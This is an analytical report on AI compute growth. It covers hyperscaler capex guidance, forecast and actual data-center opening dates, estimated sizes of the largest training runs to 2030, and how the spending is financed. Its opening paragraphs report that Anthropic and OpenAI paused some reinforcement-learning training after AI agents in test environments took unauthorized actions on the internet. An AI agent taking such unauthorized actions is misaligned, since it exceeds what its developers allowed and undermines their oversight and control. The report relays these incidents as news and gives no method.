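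Anthropic disclosed its own pause on August 31. The company had earlier said it would not need to pause if its safeguards were followed, according to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026). The pause affected reinforcement learning and followed unauthorized actions on the internet by AI agents in test environments, according to *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic stopped its high-risk training environments for several weeks, according to a Russian news report, *Anthropic остановила кибериспытания Claude после несанкционированных действий моделей* (2026). By the time of the announcement, it had restarted most reinforcement learning, but some environments were still waiting for a manual review or a better monitoring system.

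Anthropic's next delay affected pre-training. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed a new base model by more than a month and used the time to improve its protection against theft of the model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, appears to have described the same delay more fully in an essay on November 30 (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). According to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, Anthropic moved the start of pre-training from November to January, at least six weeks later, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision.

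Delays this short mostly change when a training run happens. If a developer's chip fleet grows fourfold a year, it grows about 17% in six weeks, so a run that starts later can also be a little larger. In the meantime, the developer can use the chips to serve customers or do other research. It pays rent on them either way, so spending figures would not show the delay.

A longer halt would matter more. Anthropic's January date is conditional, and the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models, so outsiders might not see a new run or a new model for some time. Anthropic is also under pressure to resume, having warned investors that training delays could postpone revenue and leave it behind its competitors. Forecasters should not expect decisions to pause to average out across companies, since OpenAI and Anthropic announced their first pauses within two weeks of each other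 after similar incidents.

### From new capacity to one final run

Combining the estimates above shows how much of a year's new AI capacity one final training run uses. The calculation requires the share of new chips that goes to one leading developer and the share of that developer's fleet used for the run.

The low case sets the developer's share at 7%, Anthropic's share of compute at the end of 2025. The middle case uses 12%, close to OpenAI's estimated share of new capacity that year. The high case uses 17%, which raises the top of Epoch AI's 10 to 15% range for OpenAI's share of operating compute to account for OpenAI's faster growth.

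The low case assumes that a frontier training run uses 8% of the fleet, the share that a GPT-4.5-sized run would use of OpenAI's 2025 fleet. The middle case assumes 25%, and the high case assumes 50%, the top of the range for GPT-4.5 in 2024.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of new capacity going to the developer | 7% | 12% | 17% |
| Share of the developer's chips in the run | 8% | 25% | 50% |
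| Share of new capacity in the run | 0.6% | 3% | 8.5% |

In the middle case, about $3 billion of every $100 billion the industry spends on AI sites pays for equipment used in one final run. The figure is $0.6 billion in the low case and $8.5 billion in the high case. These shares apply only during the run. A four-month run lasts a third of the year, so it uses 0.2 to 2.8% of the year's total chip time.

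The spending figures give a similar result. Suppose the developer gets 12% of new capacity, spends 60% of its compute budget on R&D, and spends 12% of that R&D budget on final training runs. If the largest run takes 80% of the final-run budget, it gets about 0.7% of the year's new compute, compared with 1% in the middle case above. Both calculations use the estimates for GPT-4.5, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent.

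If the industry brings 10 million H100e into operation in a year, slightly less than it probably did in 2025, the middle case puts 300,000 of them into the run. With the earlier assumptions of 100 days, 35% utilization and 16-bit speed, they would do about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The low case gives 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the high case 2.6 × 10²⁷. Adding older chips to the run would raise these totals by about a third if the developer's fleet is growing fourfold a year and it uses the same share of its old chips as of its new ones.

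Most of the fifteenfold range comes from the developer's choice of what share of its chips to use for the run. That share varies by a factor of six between the low and high cases, while the developer's share of new capacity varies by a factor of about 2.4. Better counts of the world's chips would therefore narrow the range only a little. The range would narrow much more if a developer disclosed its total fleet and the size and length of its largest run.

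## Has the signal been right so far?

Several forecasts are now old enough to check against what happened: the companies' guidance on their own spending, Epoch AI's predicted opening dates for particular sites, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 estimates of cluster sizes. We can also check whether the compute used in the largest training runs has grown in line with spending.

### Did companies spend what they said they would?

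They spent more. The table gives figures in billions of dollars, with 2025 spending taken from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*.

| Company | Guidance, early 2025 | Spent in 2025 | Guidance for 2026, January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about 105 | 134.7 | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | about 75 | 91.5 | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 60–65 | 72.2 | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
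| Microsoft | none for the calendar year | 118 | 140 or more | 175 | 170 |
| Total | | 416 | 640 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 |

Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent about 23% more in 2025 than the midpoints of their early guidance. Amazon's overshoot is somewhat overstated because its spending figure includes finance leases and its guidance did not. By October 2026, the same three companies had raised their midpoints for that year by 10 to 12%. The January figure for Microsoft was Fitzgerald's estimate of a minimum, so it is weak evidence of how well Microsoft forecasts.

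Guidance correctly indicated that spending would rise, but its estimates were too low. In January it implied that the four companies' spending would grow about 55% in 2026, and by October it implied about 75%. Part of the difference came from higher prices and added no compute. Meta's April increase of $10 billion, two-thirds of its total increase for the year, was mostly due to component prices.

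The October figures are still forecasts, and to meet them Meta and Alphabet must spend much more in the last quarter than in the previous one. Meta had spent $85.8 billion by the end of September, so it needs to spend at least $49 billion more, 41% above the previous quarter's total. Alphabet needs to spend $63–73 billion, compared with $51.4 billion in the previous quarter.

Analysts forecast spending less accurately than the companies did. Goldman Sachs reported in December 2025 that analysts' average forecast at the start of both 2024 and 2025 implied growth of about 20%, and that actual growth exceeded 50% in both years. At the time of the report, their forecast for 2026 was $527 billion for a group that included Oracle. The four companies in the table, which don't include Oracle, now expect to spend at least $193 billion more than that.

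Simply assuming that spending will grow at the same rate as the year before did better than either in the last two years. This rule gives the following results when applied to the totals in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*.

| Year | Forecast from the rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $193 billion | $154 billion |
| 2024 | $149 billion | $241 billion |
| 2025 | $377 billion | $416 billion |
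| 2026 | $718 billion | $720–740 billion, by October guidance |

The rule was 9% too low for 2025, while guidance from the three companies was 19% too low. The rule was nearly exact for 2026, but it missed both turning points, forecasting a rise in 2023, when spending fell slightly, and a fall in 2024, when spending jumped. A forecaster who already expects the boom to continue learns little from guidance. Guidance should be more useful when growth is about to change, since companies know their own plans first.

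The one recent sign of a slowdown in data-center spending was misleading. In late 2024 Microsoft slowed construction, gave up leases and told investors that its capex growth would slow. According to Platformonomics, Microsoft reversed that guidance a quarter later, and its capex rose 56% in 2025.

### Did the sites open on time?

In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast the month in which each of five US sites would pass 1 GW of site power. Its database now lists IT power, so the table converts this to site power using the factors of 1.2 and 1.4 described earlier. The Microsoft and Meta sites have a range because either factor could apply.

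| Site | Forecast date for 1 GW | IT power on that date | Site power on that date | When it passed 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | January 2026 | 626 MW | 0.75 GW | March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceX's AI business) | February 2026 | 239 MW | 0.33 GW | June 2026 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | March 2026, borderline | 321 MW | 0.39–0.45 GW | Not reached, 0.76–0.89 GW since June |
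| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | 368 MW | 0.44–0.52 GW | Not reached, 0.81–0.95 GW at the end of November |
| Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | July 2026 | 412 MW | 0.58 GW | November 2026, estimated |

On their forecast dates, the five sites had about 2.6 GW in total, roughly half of the 5 GW expected. Three passed 1 GW two to four months late, and two have not passed it.

The forecasts were more accurate for the five sites' total capacity than for individual sites. The five together passed 5 GW around November 1, about three months after the last forecast date, because New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Abilene had grown beyond 1 GW and made up for the other two. The forecasts would have been a good guide to how much large-site capacity the US would have by the end of 2026, but not to which developer would have a gigawatt in the spring.

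Some of the lateness may be measurement error. For record-holding sites, Epoch AI expects its opening dates to be within three months of the actual dates 80% of the time. New Carlisle's two-month delay is within that margin. But if dating errors were the only cause, some sites should have appeared to open early.

The sites fell behind for different reasons, mostly late in construction. At Prometheus, Meta put chips in large weatherproof tents and built gas plants beside them. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* describes northern tents that looked complete at the end of August but had no power. Drone footage showed no turbines running at the plant that would supply them. At the southern plant, infrared video showed heat rising from the roof vents of only four of the six tents. Satellite images of the finished roofs would have suggested far more working compute than Meta had.

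Part of the Prometheus shortfall comes from a change in which buildings Epoch AI counts. Epoch AI removed five ordinary Meta data centers and one tent from the site in April 2026, according to its *Changelog*, after an industry expert said they were not for the AI cluster. That lowered the planned total from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100e.

Fairwater Atlanta is a different kind of miss because the site is finished and still below the borderline level of one gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* lists all four buildings as operating since June and projects no further growth. Two more buildings are going up on the same campus, but Epoch AI doesn't know whether Microsoft will be the tenant.

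An owner can announce a data center's capacity months before the site has it, as happened with Colossus 2. On January 17, 2026, Elon Musk called it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world" and promised 1.5 GW in April. 3DTested, citing an analysis of satellite images, reported that the site had only about 350 MW of cooling. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the site's IT power that month at 239 MW, using chip counts that SpaceX later disclosed in its prospectus. The data center passed 1 GW of site power five months after Musk's post and had about 1.7 GW by the end of November.

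Forecasts made closer to the date also slipped. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a list of sites it expected to soon hold the record for computing capacity. It expected New Carlisle to reach about 820,000 H100e on June 21, ten days after publication, but Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* now dates that to October 19. It expected Prometheus to have about 840,000 H100e in late August, when the site had 536,000. Colossus 2, the exception, reached 1.1 million H100e about two weeks before the forecast date of July 1.

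Epoch AI has revised its estimates of past capacity as well as its forecasts. The June list showed Prometheus setting the record in February 2026 and again in May. On Epoch AI's current figures, it had 419,000 H100e in both months, fewer than New Carlisle, so it never held the record. The June list also showed the QTS campus in Cedar Rapids as a future record holder, but Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* shows that in late October it cut the campus's planned size from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI also named Meta as the speculative user of a site for which it had listed none in June.

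Epoch AI both made the forecasts and judged whether they came true, so the check is weaker than it looks. The October date for New Carlisle comes from a rule of thumb about how long a building takes to open after its roof is finished, and the November date for Abilene is extrapolated from earlier buildings. The strongest evidence came from outside Epoch AI, such as Oracle's April statement about how much of Abilene was running. In response, Epoch AI moved the date for the last two buildings from July to November. The delay was therefore visible three months before the original July date, and a forecaster who updated monthly would have lost little accuracy.

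### Did training compute follow spending?

Training compute grew much faster than spending. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶. Compute therefore grew 25-fold in 28 months, or about fourfold a year. Hyperscaler capex rose 2.7-fold between 2023 and 2025.

Growth rates rise as the measure gets closer to the largest training runs.

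| Measure | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Capex of the largest hyperscalers | about 1.7-fold | recent years |
| Computing power of AI chips sold | about 2.5-fold | since 2024 |
| Compute spending, OpenAI | about 3-fold | to late 2026 |
| Compute of the largest single site | 3.3-fold (2.3 to 5.1) | August 2024 to mid-2026 |
| Compute spending, Anthropic | about 4-fold | to late 2026 |
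| Compute of the largest training runs | 4- to 5-fold | to 2025 |

Two factors roughly account for the gap between the first row and the last. Epoch AI estimated that spending on frontier training runs grew about 2.5-fold a year. Capex grew 1.7-fold, so the largest run's cost must have grown about 1.5-fold a year relative to capex. Total training compute grew fourfold, so each dollar spent on training bought about 1.6 times as much compute as the year before. The split is approximate because the three rates cover somewhat different years.

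The 1.6 comes mainly from better chips, along with cheaper number formats and better use of the hardware, and could continue for some time. The 1.5 comes from concentrating more of the industry's spending on one cluster, which cannot continue for long. Aschenbrenner put the cost of the cluster that trained GPT-4 at about $500 million, or 0.3% of what the hyperscalers spent in 2022. Colossus 1 cost about $11 billion, or 2.6% of their 2025 spending. Colossus 2 would cost about $47 billion at Epoch AI's usual price, or 6% of their 2026 spending. The Colossus percentages only compare size, because SpaceX owns both sites and the hyperscalers' accounts include neither. Four more doublings from 6% would make one site cost nearly as much as the four companies' entire spending.

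Concentration also explains why total capex gave little warning of the largest known runs, Grok 3 and Grok 4. Both came from xAI, which nobody counted as a hyperscaler, and forecasters who anticipated them were watching one building in Memphis.

The comparison becomes much harder after 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the training compute of their leading models, so outsiders have to infer it from the chips used and the training time. GPT-4.5 is one of the better-studied cases, yet Epoch AI's ranges for its chips and training time still allow anything from about 1 × 10²⁶ to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 30 to 40% utilization. That sixfold range is more than a year's growth at the old rate, so an estimate this uncertain cannot show whether the next model kept to the trend or fell a year behind.

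The simplest form of the signal, that more data-center spending means more training compute, already failed for GPT-5. OpenAI's data-center power roughly tripled during 2025, while the training compute of its flagship model very likely fell.

The newer estimates cover the inputs to training. In autumn 2026 Epoch AI published figures for chip sales, Anthropic's and OpenAI's compute spending, and inference capacity, which it measures by how fast chips can run AI agents. Inference capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' computing power grew 2.6-fold. The latest chips have improved more at running models than at raw arithmetic, so a growing part of what buyers pay for will not show up in a FLOP count.

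The evidence for 2023 to 2025 supports a link between spending and the size of the largest training runs, with a multiplier that kept rising. For 2026, it links spending only to the size of the largest sites. It is unknown whether developers used those sites for proportionally larger runs.

### Did Aschenbrenner's 2026 cluster arrive?

Two sites now fit Aschenbrenner's June 2024 forecast for the largest training cluster of 2026.

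| | Forecast for 2026 | Colossus 2 | Abilene |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100e | about 1 million | 1.48 million | 1.02 million |
| Power | about 1 GW | 1.25 GW IT, about 1.7 GW for the site | 0.82 GW IT, about 1.2 GW for the site |
| Cost | tens of billions | about $47 billion | about $31 billion |

Colossus 2 passed 1 million H100e in June 2026, almost exactly two years after the essay appeared. Growth in between also matched the essay's rule of half an order of magnitude, or about 3.2-fold, a year. That rule takes 100,000 H100e in 2024 to about 320,000 in 2025, and New Carlisle had 300,000 by June 2025 and 471,000 by December. Epoch AI later measured growth of 3.3-fold a year.

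That close agreement is partly luck, since Epoch AI's plausible range runs from 2.3 to 5.1 and two of the ten data points behind it were the Prometheus records that have since disappeared. Aschenbrenner's forecast still has the best result of any here. It looked two years ahead, and he published it before construction had started at most of these sites.

He made his forecast by extending a trend, and the projects he cited as evidence proved much worse predictors than the trend. None of them is among the five largest sites today. The largest site belongs to a company that had not yet opened its first cluster when he wrote. In 2024, a forecaster could have learned from a list of announced projects roughly how big the industry was willing to build, but almost nothing about who would build or where.

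The forecast, however, was for a training cluster, one machine that a developer could use for a single run. Anthropic, SpaceX's own AI business and Cursor share Colossus 2. OpenAI has Abilene to itself, but Epoch AI cautions that a site's buildings may not be networked together. So a million H100e exist in one place, but nobody outside the companies knows whether that many have ever worked on one model.

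His next row, 10 million H100e in 2028, will be a harder test. Epoch AI projects 4.2 million for OpenAI's Shackelford campus by the end of that year, and even that would be less than half of his figure.

### What research on capital plans adds

Economists were studying how well companies' plans predict their spending long before AI. *The Distributed Lag Between Capital Appropriations and Expenditures* (Shirley Almon, 1965) examined large US manufacturers. An appropriation is money that a company's directors approve for a project, so it is closer to a signed commitment than to a press release. Almon estimated that the companies spent each quarter's appropriations over about two years, with spending peaking about a year after approval, and that they eventually spent roughly nine-tenths of the approved money.

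Owen Lamont's *Investment Plans and Stock Returns* (2000) used a US government survey of how much companies planned to invest in the coming year. These plans explained more than three-quarters of the variation in annual growth of real business investment across the economy. Lamont's explanation was that companies decide to invest before they spend the money, so their plans respond to news sooner than their spending does.

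Both results support the basic reasoning behind the signal, and the shape of Almon's lag is the most useful part. Spending follows a commitment over many quarters, as at Abilene, where buildings opened over 14 months. Assigning a whole campus to its opening date is an error that Almon's method was designed to avoid. The length of the lag applies less well to data centers, because two years was enough for a 1950s factory but some of Anthropic's contracts run for more than ten years.

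Lamont's three-quarters figure describes how well plans track the ups and downs of growth, so plans that were always 20% too low could still score very well. The AI companies' guidance also seems to have been consistently too low so far, and a forecaster can correct for that bias as long as it stays stable. The bias was about 23% in 2025 and, for the same three companies, 11% so far in 2026. Two years are not enough to show whether it is shrinking.

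The survey also covered many companies, so when one delayed a factory, another was usually ahead of schedule, and the errors partly cancelled. The four hyperscalers buy from the same chipmakers and wait for the same transformers and memory, so their errors tend to go in the same direction. Their guidance is also public, and investors reward or punish it, whereas companies answering a government survey had much less reason to impress anyone.

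The survey covered several recessions, but the AI figures cover only one boom, during which every error in annual guidance that can be checked was an underestimate. Nobody has yet seen how well these companies' plans predict their spending when demand falls, which is when a planner would most want the signal to work. The closest examples so far are Microsoft's reversal in late 2024 and the small fall in hyperscaler spending in 2023.

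## What do present commitments imply for training runs up to 2030?

None of the four largest spenders has published a capex figure for 2027, but three have told investors that their spending will rise. Fitzgerald quotes Amazon's plan to spend "meaningfully more" than this year's $220 billion and Alphabet's expectation that its capex will "increase significantly". Microsoft expects faster growth in the first half of the year. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies, including Meta, will probably spend a total of $1 trillion unless the industry decides to slow down.

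Other forecasters have published totals.

| Forecaster | Companies counted | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICICI Bank | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | $729 billion | $1.07 trillion |
| Bank of America | "hyperscalers" | | up to $1.16 trillion |
| Nvidia's finance chief | the five largest hyperscalers | | about $1.3 trillion |
| TrendForce, a research firm | ICICI's five and four Chinese companies | $957 billion | over $1.5 trillion |

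These figures come from NDTV Profit's *Reverse Crowding Out* (2026), LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), the German investor article *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta* (2026) and Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*, in that order. ICICI's figure is probably low, because its 2026 total for five companies is no higher than what the four besides Oracle already forecast. Nvidia sells the chips, so it has a reason to be optimistic. TrendForce's growth rate is 60%, and Bank of America's total is also about 60% above the four companies' 2026 forecast, so 60% is a reasonable middle estimate.

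Chip supply may limit training runs before budgets do. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* (2026), Nvidia's customers forecast in August that their demand would double in a year, but Nvidia thought its suppliers could support only about 70% growth. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia raised this estimate to 75% in November. Some of this growth will come from Nvidia's planned price changes, not from more compute.

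SpaceX's plan is the most ambitious. Finance.ua, relaying the *Financial Times*, reports that the company plans to spend $278 billion in 2027, up from $88.1 billion this year. It had spent $48.1 billion by the end of September, according to Volný's *SpaceX může na AI potřebovat bilion dolarů* (2026), so it needs to spend another $40 billion in one quarter to reach this year's figure. Elon Musk said on an October earnings call that SpaceX could add about 10 GW in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX Could Add About 10 Gigawatts of Ground AI Capacity* (2026). That would bring its total to around 13 GW. At Epoch AI's prices, servers and networking for 10 GW would cost $260 billion, about a third of the revenue that Nvidia's growth forecast implies for its next fiscal year. Musk also announced Colossus 2's first gigawatt five months before the site had it. The scenarios below therefore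 don't count SpaceX's plan separately.

Oracle is the only large spender that has said when its capex will fall. UDN reports that Oracle expects capex to peak in fiscal 2027 and 2028 and decline the year after, and that it then plans to fund its growth without outside money. It expects to have more than 10 GW by the end of fiscal 2028 (May 2028), including 7 GW it has yet to deliver. Oracle equips most of OpenAI's Stargate sites, so lower spending from mid-2028 would mean fewer openings from about 2029, unless another company takes over.

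### Three scenarios

Turning these budgets into training runs takes two estimates: how much compute the whole industry will have, and how much of it one developer will put into one run. The calculation uses these assumptions:

- The world had 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025 and had added 11 million of them that year, when Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent $416 billion. Other buyers' spending keeps pace with theirs.
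- The four companies spend $730 billion in 2026 and 60% more, about $1.17 trillion, in 2027.
- Each dollar buys 30% more compute every year, and no chips retire.
- The leading developer has 15% of the world's compute in mid-2027, 20% in mid-2028 and 25% in mid-2030. OpenAI had 11% at the end of 2025.
- A run lasts 100 days at 35% utilization with 16-bit numbers, so each H100e contributes about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP.

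New compute in 2026 is then 11 million × (730 ÷ 416) × 1.3, or 25 million H100e. In 2027 it is 25 million × 1.6 × 1.3, or 52 million. The world's total rises from 16 million to 41 million at the end of 2026 and 93 million at the end of 2027, so about 67 million are running in mid-2027. The leading developer has 10 million of those. If it trains a model on a quarter of them, roughly the share of OpenAI's fleet that GPT-4.5 seems to have used, the run takes about 0.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If it uses 80%, the run takes 2.4 × 10²⁸.

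The scenarios share the 2026 figures and differ after that:

- **On time.** Most commitments arrive when promised. After 2027, spending grows at the rate in Bank of America's forecast for global data-center spending, which rises from $1 trillion in 2026 to $2.1 trillion in 2028 and $2.93 trillion in 2030 (CNA's *Data center spending to more than double to $2.1 trillion by 2028* (2026)). That means growth of 31% in 2028 and 18% in each of the next two years.
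- **One-year slip.** The money is the same, but every increase in the yearly pace comes a year late. The industry adds another 25 million H100e in 2027, the planned 52 million in 2028, and so on.
- **Flat after 2027.** Spending stays at $1.17 trillion a year. ICICI's forecast is close to this, since it rises only from $1.07 trillion in 2027 to $1.21 trillion in 2030.

| World's compute at mid-year | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
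|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 67 million H100e | 138 million | 420 million |
| One-year slip | 54 million | 92 million | 280 million |
| Flat after 2027 | 67 million | 127 million | 310 million |

In the next table, the lower figure in each range uses a quarter of the leading developer's chips and the higher figure uses 80%.

| Largest feasible run, in 10²⁸ FLOP | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
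| On time | 0.8–2.4 | 2.1–6.7 | 8–26 |
| One-year slip | 0.6–1.9 | 1.4–4.5 | 5–17 |
| Flat after 2027 | 0.8–2.4 | 1.9–6.2 | 6–19 |

The scenarios differ by a factor of about 1.5 in 2030, but the share of its chips a developer chooses to use changes the size of the run by a factor of more than three. If a developer used only 8% of its chips, as a GPT-4.5-sized run would have done in 2025, its run would be a third the size of the lower figures. For 2027 and 2028, the outcome will probably lie between the first two rows, because large sites have mostly opened two to eight months late.

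Growth in training compute slows in every scenario. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, so reaching 0.8 × 10²⁸ in 2027 would continue the old pace of about fourfold a year. After 2027, even if everything is on time, the lower figures grow 2.7-fold to 2028 and then about twofold a year.

These runs may not fit at one site. A run at the lower on-time figure for 2028 would need 7 million H100e, but Epoch AI projects that the largest site will have about 4 million at the end of that year. A developer would have to link several sites or use one that nobody has started building.

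The 2030 column depends heavily on contracts that companies have not signed. Anthropic's obligations from late 2027 to 2030 average $117 billion a year, which would pay for about 14 GW at Epoch AI's figure of $8.5 billion a year to own and run a gigawatt. If compute per gigawatt keeps improving by a third a year, 14 GW would hold roughly 26 million H100e in mid-2028 and 45 million in mid-2030. The on-time scenario gives the leading developer 28 million in 2028 and 106 million in 2030. Anthropic's contracts are roughly large enough for the 2028 figure but cover less than half of the 2030 one. The actual coverage would be lower, because tenants pay more per gigawatt than owners do.

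Power supply could also constrain the on-time scenario. At Bank of America's own price of $49 million per megawatt, $2.93 trillion would pay for 60 GW of new data centers in 2030 alone. In 2024, Epoch AI's central estimate was that all US data centers could reach 90 GW by 2030.

If chip improvements raised the compute a dollar buys by only 20% a year, the industry would add about a third less compute in 2030. If they raised it by 40% a year, the industry would add about 45% more.

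### The headroom argument

The scenarios assume that the leading developer keeps growing faster than the industry. Epoch AI argued in May 2026 that this can last only a few years, because developers cannot use more than all the compute there is. In its example, the two largest developers start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year, while the world's total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

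share after *t* years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)ᵗ

This gives 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five. After that, the two developers could grow only about as fast as the industry's spending and chips allowed.

The example's round numbers are close to the evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 18% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025, and OpenAI's compute had grown about fourfold a year. OpenAI's internal forecast is for a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts of data-center capacity in 2027. If that means 12 GW by the end of 2027, its power capacity will have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2025, down from threefold a year earlier.

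The headroom would run out sooner if other developers also grew faster than the industry. The five developers that Epoch AI counts as leading had 38% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, and at the same rates they would reach 100% by mid-2029. They would stop well short of that, because AI chips will still have other uses.

To keep quadrupling training compute after that point, developers would need industry capex to more than double every year, even with better chips. Doubling annually from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring capex to $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI estimates that $1 trillion is almost 1% of the world's economic output and thinks such growth would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated the economy.

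Much of the growth in the scenarios comes from the leading developer's rising share of the world's compute. If that share stayed at 11%, the developer's on-time run in 2030 would use 3.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP at the lower figure instead of 8 × 10²⁸.

But growth would continue even if headroom ran out. In the flat scenario, the world's compute quadruples between the end of 2027 and the end of 2030, because companies keep adding better chips to those they already have.

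### The case for a slowdown

Edelman and Ho argue that longer lead times delay each new round of investment, which is one reason to expect slower growth. Vladimir Nesov reaches a similar conclusion from cost alone in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025).

Nesov compares the cluster that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with the one planned at Abilene for 2026. The Abilene cluster has about 160 times the raw computing power, which amounts to 3.55-fold growth a year. Chips became only about 1.4 times as cost-effective each year, so most of the growth came from larger budgets. He estimates that the cost of a frontier training system rose about 2.35-fold a year, to $22–28 billion for Abilene. At that pace, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he considers barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thinks nobody will pay unless AI has become far more capable by then.

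Once budgets stop growing, compute grows only as fast as chips improve. Nesov expects the largest training systems to grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. If chips improve 1.4-fold a year, the next 2,000-fold increase would take another 22 years, until about 2050.

His $140 billion system could train a model with about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is within the on-time range for 2028. The sites now under construction are smaller. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the largest by power in Epoch AI's projections for 2028, would cost about $86 billion at Epoch AI's usual price.

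Nesov also doubts that developers could make good use of so much compute. He estimates that the most compute-efficient design for a 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP model would need 1,400 trillion tokens (word fragments) of training data, so developers might have to repeat 100 trillion tokens of text 14 times. He also thought reinforcement learning might mostly draw out abilities a model already had. He wrote this in spring 2025, soon after the first reasoning models came out, and expected the question to be largely settled by 2028.

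Commenters on his post agreed that growth would slow but not on how much. One calculated that chip production could keep growing 1.3-fold a year and chip performance 1.2-fold, for combined growth of about 1.56-fold a year instead of 1.4-fold. A second expected chip factories to run short of capacity around 2028 even if investment continued, but thought Nvidia's profit margins would shrink and make data centers 30–60% cheaper. Nesov replied that removing those margins would help only once and would shorten the 22 years by less than three. The second commenter also thought that AI progress would slow visibly only around 2031 or 2032, two or three years after compute, because researchers need time to learn to use larger clusters.

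### Revenue and better chips

Nesov forecasts that budgets will stop growing unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. Since he wrote that, Anthropic's annualized revenue has grown from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026. This growth is the best evidence against his dates, because contracts for future compute depend on expected revenue. But it isn't conclusive, because a $770 billion system would cost more than 16 times Anthropic's annualized revenue.

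Chips may also improve faster than Nesov's figure of 1.4-fold a year, at least for a while, as Epoch AI's projections for Google's Omaha campus suggest. This would delay the slowdown he describes without removing its cause.

### Can the money keep coming?

Free cash flow is the cash a company earns from its operations minus its capex. It turned negative in the September 2026 quarter for three of the four biggest spenders, at −$33.5 billion for Amazon, −$9.1 billion for Alphabet and −$2.1 billion for Meta, according to Finance.ua. A year earlier the three had a combined surplus of $36.4 billion. Microsoft still had a surplus of $18.6 billion.

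Alphabet's bad quarter included a European fine and the cost of stocking chip systems for sale, but the companies' cash flow also fell over the full year. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' free cash flow over twelve months fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. ICICI expects capex at its five companies to take 90% of their operating cash in 2026 and 104% in 2027, up from 45% between 2022 and 2025. Bank of America expects a shortfall of about $163 billion in 2027.

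The companies are covering the difference largely by borrowing. LaC News24 reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026. Goldman Sachs expects their debt to grow by another $400 billion in 2027. That is more than twice the shortfall Bank of America estimates, so the largest companies can probably pay for their 2027 plans if investors keep buying their bonds.

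Whether investors will support this spending is less certain. The four companies lost almost $900 billion of market value after their results, Finance.ua reports. ICICI warns that AI companies now compete with the US government for long-term loans, comparing about $500 billion of AI debt with $424 billion of long-dated Treasury bonds, according to NDTV Profit. The comparison looks exaggerated, because ICICI's estimate of all AI borrowing in 2026, including shorter loans, is also roughly $500 billion, and only 23% of the hyperscalers' bonds have very long terms.

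Frontier developers and neoclouds have less cash, so their plans depend more on their ability to borrow. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) found nearly $50 billion of debt behind a plan that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion.

The larger part, $34.5 billion, pays for more than 1 GW of Google's TPU systems. A company created for the purpose borrows the money, buys the systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders, who can claim the equipment if the rent stops. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the systems arrive. If Anthropic defaults, the chip supplier Broadcom covers losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion.

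The other $15.2 billion pays for five data centers with 1.43 GW of IT power. Developers build the data centers and lease them to Fluidstack, a neocloud that supplies the space to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover some of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

| Borrowing | Amount | Interest rate | Supplier's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main TPU loan | $24 billion | 5.75% | Broadcom |
| TPU loan repaid last | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | None |
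| TeraWulf's Lake Mariner buildings | $3.2 billion | 7.75% | Google, once leases begin |

The gap between the first two rates reflects more than Broadcom's help, because lenders of the $24 billion are also repaid first. But it can be used to estimate how much expensive debt matters. For a gigawatt of capacity costing $38 billion, an extra 2.75 percentage points of interest adds about $1 billion a year, or 12% of Epoch AI's estimate of the annual cost of owning and running it. About five months of chip improvement would offset that, so the rates alone are unlikely to stop construction.

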